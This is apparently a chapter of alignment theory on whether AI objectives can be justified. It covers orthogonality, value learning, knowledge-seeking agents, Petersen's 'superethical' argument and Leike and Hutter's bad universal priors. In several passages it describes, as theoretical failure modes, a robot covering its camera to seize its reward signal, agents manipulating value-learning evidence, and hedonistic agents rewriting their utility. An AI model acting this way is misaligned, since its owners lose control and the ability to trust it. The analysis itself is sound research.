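Whether a robot's objective matches its owner's wishes is a separate question from whether the objective is justified. If an owner wants her robot to count the hairs on her carpet and it does, its objective matches her wishes, but it is hard to see what would justify that objective. If she buys a robot to clean and it feeds the hungry instead, its objective has an excellent justification but doesn't match her wishes.

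### The orthogonality thesis

Philosophers call the claim that objectives are unconstrained the orthogonality thesis. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) states that nearly any level of intelligence could in principle go with nearly any final goal. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends. A superintelligent machine could therefore have the sole goal of counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay.

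Bostrom allows some exceptions. A very simple system may lack the memory to hold a complicated goal, and an intelligent mind that urgently wants to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long. The thesis is also about which minds are possible, regardless of how easy they are to build. He thinks a machine that counts sand would be easier to build than one with human values.

Formal agent theory supports the thesis by construction, because the recursion takes beliefs ρ and utility u as separate inputs. Wyeth and Hutter say their general class of utility functions covers the earlier proposals by Mennen, Hibbard and Orseau. The class requires utility to be continuous, so the theory excludes a few goals, such as pressing a button as late as possible while still pressing it eventually. This restriction doesn't depend on whether a goal is sensible or good.

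This shows only that ideal agents can have almost any goal, and theorists defined those agents so that their beliefs and goals are separate. Critics doubt that the separation holds for every mind. Dung writes in *Is Superintelligence Necessarily Moral?* that an opponent of the orthogonality thesis has to hold that moral reasoning and knowledge limit a system's final goals. He cites Müller and Cannon, who argue that even humans can reconsider their goals by asking whether they are reasonable and morally defensible. A superintelligence might do the same.

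Bostrom's narrow definition of intelligence answers part of this. He discusses Derek Parfit's imaginary man who cares about all his future pain except pain on a Tuesday. Parfit thought this preference irrational, but the man could still be excellent at planning. Similarly, even if moral facts exist and motivate anyone who fully grasps them, a machine could be superb at planning and lack the faculty for grasping them. But this answer leaves open whether the methods that produce great planning skill would usually produce that faculty too, so the thesis doesn't show that strange goals are likely.

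### Who supplies the content

The designers of a reward maximizer don't have to write a goal, because whoever controls the reward signal supplies one. A cleaning robot's formula is the same whether its owner rewards clean floors or dirty ones. She may have good reasons to reward clean floors, but they are reasons for her to send the signal. Once the robot covers its camera, it still maximizes the same number, but nobody's reasons justify that number.

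If utility depends on histories or on states of the world, someone has to write the utility function. A well-designed function of this kind removes one cause of mismatch, the agent taking control of its reward signal. But defining utility over histories or states doesn't restrict which outcomes the function can favor. A state utility can count dirty floors as easily as clean ones, and the definition gives no reason to prefer either.

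| Objective | What someone still has to choose | What could justify the choice | How it can miss what designers want |
|---|---|---|---|
| Received reward | Who or what sends the reward | The sender's reasons, while the sender controls the signal | The agent takes over the signal |
| Utility over histories | A number for every history | Reasons for the goal behind the numbers | The agent finds a trick the designers didn't foresee |
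| Utility over modeled states | A goal, and how its terms match the model | Reasons for the goal | The terms match the wrong part of the model |
| A learned utility | Candidate functions, their starting weights and a rule for evidence | Reasons to follow that evidence | The rule misreads the evidence, or the agent manipulates it |
| Knowledge | A prior, a measure of learning and a horizon | The worth of knowledge | The agent doesn't care what happens to anyone |

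### What a value learner takes on trust

The designers of Dewey's value learner still pick its objective, because the agent is mathematically equivalent to one with a fixed utility function over histories. Even so, the value learner looks like the best candidate for an agent without an arbitrary objective, since it starts out uncertain about which utility function is right and learns from evidence. *Machines learning values* (Petersen 2020) discusses Bostrom's example of an agent that must realize whatever values somebody has described in a sealed envelope. The agent's guesses about the contents change as it learns, while its goal of realizing the values described there stays fixed. Bostrom calls such a standard for judging candidate utility functions a value criterion.

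The designers' choice of criterion can determine entirely what an agent concludes from the evidence. Suppose two robots each give a probability of 0.5 to the owner wanting the floor scrubbed and 0.5 to her wanting it left alone, and both read a note that says "please scrub". One robot's rule treats her notes as right 95% of the time. The other's treats them as tests of its judgment that mean the opposite 95% of the time. The first robot becomes 95% sure that it should scrub, and the second becomes 95% sure that it shouldn't. Both rules obey the laws of probability. If two candidates fit all possible evidence equally well, as several did for the owner who never cleaned her study, their relative odds never change from those the designers set.

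Value learning still reduces mismatch a great deal if the rule is roughly right, because the designers can be wrong about what the owner wants and the robot can find out. It does less to justify the objective. If a robot learns its owner's wishes perfectly, its objective is only as well justified as serving those wishes. If she wants the neighbor's cat poisoned, the robot's objective will include poisoning it. Learning adds no further justification unless some of the evidence is about what is actually worth doing.

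### Knowledge as a target that needs no teacher

Orseau proposed the knowledge-seeking agent partly to avoid this dependence on people, which he says arguably makes AIXI an incomplete definition of a generally intelligent agent. The knowledge-seeking agent's utility comes from beliefs that every agent in the theory already has, so the designers add nothing about rooms, cameras or people.

This difference makes knowledge the strongest candidate in the theory for an objective that isn't arbitrary. But at least two other objectives need no teacher either. The prediction-seeking agent's utility also comes from its own beliefs. Ring and Orseau describe the knowledge-seeking agent as "in many ways the opposite" of the prediction-seeking agent, and both are equally well defined mathematically.

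Changing the knowledge-seeking robot's utility from −ρ(h) to ρ(h) produces a third objective. Covering the camera would then be worth 1 and cleaning 0.625 on average, so the robot would avoid learning anything. It wouldn't need a teacher either, so not needing one can't be what makes knowledge a better goal than ignorance.

Knowledge is useful for nearly any goal and ignorance rarely is, which a defender of knowledge-seeking could cite, but this only shows that knowledge is a good means. Bostrom argues that agents with very different final goals will share many intermediate ones. Gaining information is a good example, since even AIXI explores for as long as it expects exploring to increase its reward. Money also helps with most goals, and most people don't conclude that it is worth having for its own sake.

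Another defense of the knowledge-seeker is that the delusion box doesn't corrupt it. That is a reason to choose this agent if one already wants an agent that investigates the world, but it doesn't justify wanting one.

### Aims built into agency

Some philosophers argue that every agent has a certain aim simply because it is an agent, so nobody has to choose it. Christine Korsgaard, for example, follows Immanuel Kant in arguing that anyone who seeks a consistent policy for acting is thereby committed to morality. If she is right, the recursion leaves something out, because it describes agents that have consistent policies without being committed to morality.

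Allan Gibbard replied to Korsgaard by imagining a Caligula who aims to maximize suffering and is thoroughly coherent about it. The von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms require an agent's preferences to fit together, and an agent that maximizes expected suffering satisfies all four. To rule him out, Korsgaard needs a stronger consistency requirement than those axioms impose, and the dispute is then about whether agents have to meet it.

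David Velleman gives agency a different aim, self-understanding. On his view, a person acts in ways that make sense to her, given her picture of herself. An agent with only this aim would resemble the prediction-seeker more than the knowledge-seeker, since it could succeed by doing what it already expected to do. The aim also leaves open much about how to act, since burglary can make sense to someone who thinks of himself as a burglar.

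Both views face an objection that David Enoch raised in 2006. Even if a true agent must have the aim in question, something could lack that aim and resemble an agent in every other way, and Enoch asks why it should care that it doesn't qualify. AIXI chooses actions to maximize reward, whether or not it meets the philosophers' definition of an agent.

### Petersen's argument that a superintelligence would become ethical

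In *Superintelligence as superethical*, Petersen (2016) tries to reach an ethical conclusion from claims that Bostrom mostly accepts. Petersen argues that a machine with a complex goal has to work out what that goal is, and can do so only by making its goals and beliefs fit together. On this argument, the process will lead the machine to consider the goals of its later selves, then those of its makers, and finally everyone's.

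The argument starts from the difficulty of writing a goal down. A machine told to make as many paperclips as possible needs to know whether staples count, and whether a clip counts if it is 20 nanometers long or if nobody is left to use it. Programmers can't answer every such question in advance, so the machine must learn the rest. This fits with the trouble Hibbard and others had specifying goals, but it applies only to complex goals. Petersen acknowledges that designers might describe one kind of clip by its alloy, shape and size and tell the machine to maximize that. A reward maximizer is an even clearer exception, because its goal is a number in its latest observation, so it has no details of the goal to learn.

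Petersen then raises a puzzle he calls Hume's dilemma. If a machine changes its final goal for a reason, it must have judged the old goal by some further standard, and that standard was its real final goal. If it changes the goal for no reason, it hasn't learned anything. Petersen's solution is to make coherence the standard. For example, a machine that learns a certain material doesn't exist should drop the goal of making paperclips from it, and a machine whose goals both require and forbid tiny paperclips has to resolve the conflict. He argues that coherence is substantial enough to guide such revisions but too formal to count as a goal itself.

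Petersen concedes in his later paper that an agent can't seek coherence for its own sake and has to start from goals it already has. Gibbard's Caligula could spend years making his plans more coherent and still love suffering.

Even with acceptable starting goals, coherence can leave the answer open. In the later paper Petersen uses the example of Howard Raiffa, a decision theorist who had to choose between jobs at Harvard and Columbia. Petersen invents scores for three of the things Raiffa might have cared about:

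| | Research | Comfort | Culture | Total with weights 5, 3, 2 | Total with weights 3, 3, 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harvard | 7 | 8 | 4 | 67 | 61 |
| Columbia | 5 | 6 | 9 | 61 | 69 |

Either set of weights gives a coherent decision. Petersen doesn't think such choices are arbitrary, because people fret over them as if one answer were better. But someone with several goals and no fixed way to trade them off would fret too. Petersen's design for a value learner combines many simple rewards into one complex goal, and he admits that the right mixture would be hard to find and that there might be only one attempt.

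Petersen then argues that an agent's goals should also cohere over time, using Sharon Street's variation on Parfit's Tuesday example. In it, Hortense schedules painful surgery for a Tuesday to save money on anesthetic. She knows that when Tuesday comes she will be horrified and cancel, so she has to force her later self to go, perhaps by hiring thugs to drag her to the hospital. An agent that wants its plans carried out needs its later selves to share its goals. This argument is fairly secure for realistic agents, which protect their present utility function, but it fails for hedonistic agents, which replace theirs with "return 1".

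Petersen argues that there is no sharp line between a later self and a separate successor for software, because a program can copy itself, merge memories with another or rewrite most of its code. He borrows Bostrom's phrase "teleological thread" for a series of such agents that share a purpose. He also argues that a machine that designs its successors to pursue its own goals will see that its makers designed it to pursue theirs, and so will treat its makers' goals as relevant to its own, or even as the same.

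The argument depends on this step, which is also its weakest. The household robot has a reason to influence tomorrow's robot, because what tomorrow's robot does affects whether the floor is clean, but yesterday's intentions have no such effect. Children usually know what their parents hoped they would become, and many take those hopes seriously without adopting them. Bostrom also identifies threads by their final values. If the robot's goal differs from its maker's, by that test the two are on different threads, and the idea of a thread can't settle which goal the robot should have.

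Designers could supply the missing step by building a value learner whose rule treats their intentions as evidence about the right utility function. Petersen's conclusion would then be much more plausible for that machine, but only because they chose the rule.

In the final step, the machine recognizes that its makers are successors of other people, stops distinguishing its makers' goals from everyone else's, and looks for the most coherent combination. Petersen thinks this "plausibly just is ethical reasoning". It may be, if the combination gives each person's goals a fair weight. But a machine could also combine everyone's goals by weighting them according to how forcefully people pursue them, and few people would consider that ethical.

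Petersen puts the chance that superintelligences would automatically be ethical at about 30%, because the argument needs so many plausible claims to be true. Six independent claims, each 82% likely, would have about that chance of all being true. The step from the makers' intentions to the machine's own goal seems much less than 82% likely, so 30% looks too high for machines that nobody designed to learn from their makers.

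### If there are facts about value

Moral realists hold that some things are right or wrong whatever anyone thinks. On this view, a utility function can be correct, and a value learner's evidence about value can be evidence about a fact. This gives value learning its best chance of producing an objective that is justified, not just one that matches somebody's wishes.

Even if such facts exist, the agent can learn about them only by observing something that depends on them. If it would see the same things whichever utility function were correct, Bayes' rule would never change its beliefs about which one is. Realists answer that people's considered moral judgments track the facts at least roughly. The agent could then learn from those judgments, as it might learn the temperature from many people with imprecise thermometers.

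How much it learns depends on how reliable it takes the judgments to be. Imagine an agent that thinks two utility functions equally likely to be correct and hears ten people independently favor the first:

| Assumed chance that each judgment is right | Agent's confidence in the favored function |
|---|---|
| 60% | 98.3% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 40% | 1.7% |

People can check a thermometer against boiling water, but they have no agreed way to check moral judgments except against other moral judgments. The designers therefore have to supply a figure for how reliable moral judgments are, or a method for finding one. A realist may fairly reply that people can check perceptions only against other perceptions too. That makes the assumption of reliability defensible, but people disagree far more about moral questions than about whether water is boiling.

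The agent must also be built to pursue whatever it finds. An agent could become certain that cruelty is wrong and treat this as just another fact it knows, as the knowledge-seeking robot would. Bostrom's reply to moral realism also applies, since an agent with a strong enough standing desire for something else could know the truth about value and not act on it. Realism could therefore justify some objectives, but agents could still have others.

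### How the prior can settle what an agent does

Every objective in the theory relies on the agent's prior. The universal prior is less neutral than it looks, because it weights programs by length, which depends on the programming language. The choice of language matters little for prediction, since it changes the bound on the number of errors only by a constant. But *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows that it can completely change how AIXI behaves.

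Their main example is the dogmatic prior. Choose any computable policy, such as standing still in the hall, and a small number ε, say 0.05. Then imagine a threat world that behaves exactly like the agent's ordinary mixture of worlds until the agent departs from the policy, after which its reward is 0 forever. The new prior gives weight 1/2 to the threat world and ε/2 to the ordinary mixture. It is still universal, because every computable environment keeps some weight. Suppose the robot expects a reward of 0.1 per day if it stands still:

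| | Threat world | Ordinary worlds | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.952 | 0.048 | |
| Stand still | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Do anything else | 0 | At most 1 | At most 0.048 |

The robot stands still, and its belief in the threat never changes, because the threat world and the ordinary mixture predict the same observations as long as it obeys. It would break the rule only if it came to expect almost no value from standing still. Leike and Hutter prove that, for an agent with a finite lifetime, every policy is the only optimal one under some universal prior.

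A different prior makes every policy optimal. Suppose the agent will live for m steps and has two actions. Leike and Hutter construct a language in which each program begins with m bits, and each bit determines whether the two actions swap effects at the corresponding step. Both values of each bit are equally likely, so cleaning and covering the camera give AIXI the same expected reward.

These priors also undermine the claim that AIXI is the most intelligent agent. Shane Legg and Hutter proposed measuring an agent's intelligence by the same weighted average of rewards that AIXI maximizes. But if the measure uses a suitable prior, an agent that does nothing can score arbitrarily close to the maximum. An AIXI with a dogmatic prior can score arbitrarily close to the minimum on a measure with an ordinary prior.

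Leike and Hutter show that every policy meets a weaker standard, Pareto optimality. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. As in Hutter's two worlds with swapped rewards, any choice the robot might make is the best one in some environment, so a policy that chooses differently does worse there.

Researchers have looked for a natural language to replace these seemingly contrived ones, without success. In one attempt, in 2010, Markus Müller considered how easily each machine can simulate the others and searched for a stable distribution over machines, but no such distribution exists. Another idea is to accept only languages that can translate to and from a standard one with short programs. Someone must then choose the standard language, and the rule may still allow simple dogmas. For ε = 0.05, the rigged language needs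 at most five extra bits to run an ordinary program. In the other direction, the extra length is mostly that of a description of the policy and the ordinary language, and "stand still" is a very short policy.

The argument doesn't depend on reward. The swapped-actions prior makes the agent's observations independent of its actions, so any agent whose utility depends only on observations, such as the goal-seeking agent, is also indifferent. The imagined world could threaten an observation-utility maximizer by showing it a dirty room forever after any disobedience, provided that U gives this a low score. It could threaten a state-utility agent with the house burning down. Hibbard's agent plans with its single most probable program, so if that program contained the threat, the agent would treat the threat as certain.

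A knowledge-seeking agent is harder to keep obedient with a threat. The corresponding threat is that the world will go blank if the agent disobeys, leaving it nothing more to learn. If the robot gives this world a probability of 0.952, finding out whether the threat is real is worth about 0.28 bits. Suppose it could learn K more bits if the world doesn't go blank, and has to choose once between obeying forever and disobeying now. Obeying is worth K, and disobeying is worth about 0.28 + 0.048K, so it disobeys only when K is below about 0.29. If it can wait, it will put off the test until it has almost nothing left to learn by obeying. The prior affects when it disobeys, but the threat is still something to learn about, which is consistent with the finding by Orseau and colleagues that the information-gain agent learns what would follow from actions it doesn't take.

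The prior still shapes what counts as knowledge for this agent. If it is undecided whether a new spray works and 99% sure that its vacuum does, testing the spray is worth 1 bit and testing the vacuum is worth 0.08 bits. With the opposite prior, it would test the vacuum first.

Leike and Hutter's own partial remedy is to add exploration to a reward maximizer, as BayesExp does, because the average performance of such an agent approaches the optimum under any universal prior. But they point out that this requires BayesExp to take actions that it expects to be extremely dangerous or to lose it a great deal of reward. Such an agent will eventually test a threat contained in its prior, which reveals whether the threat is false but leaves the agent unable to earn any more reward if it is real.
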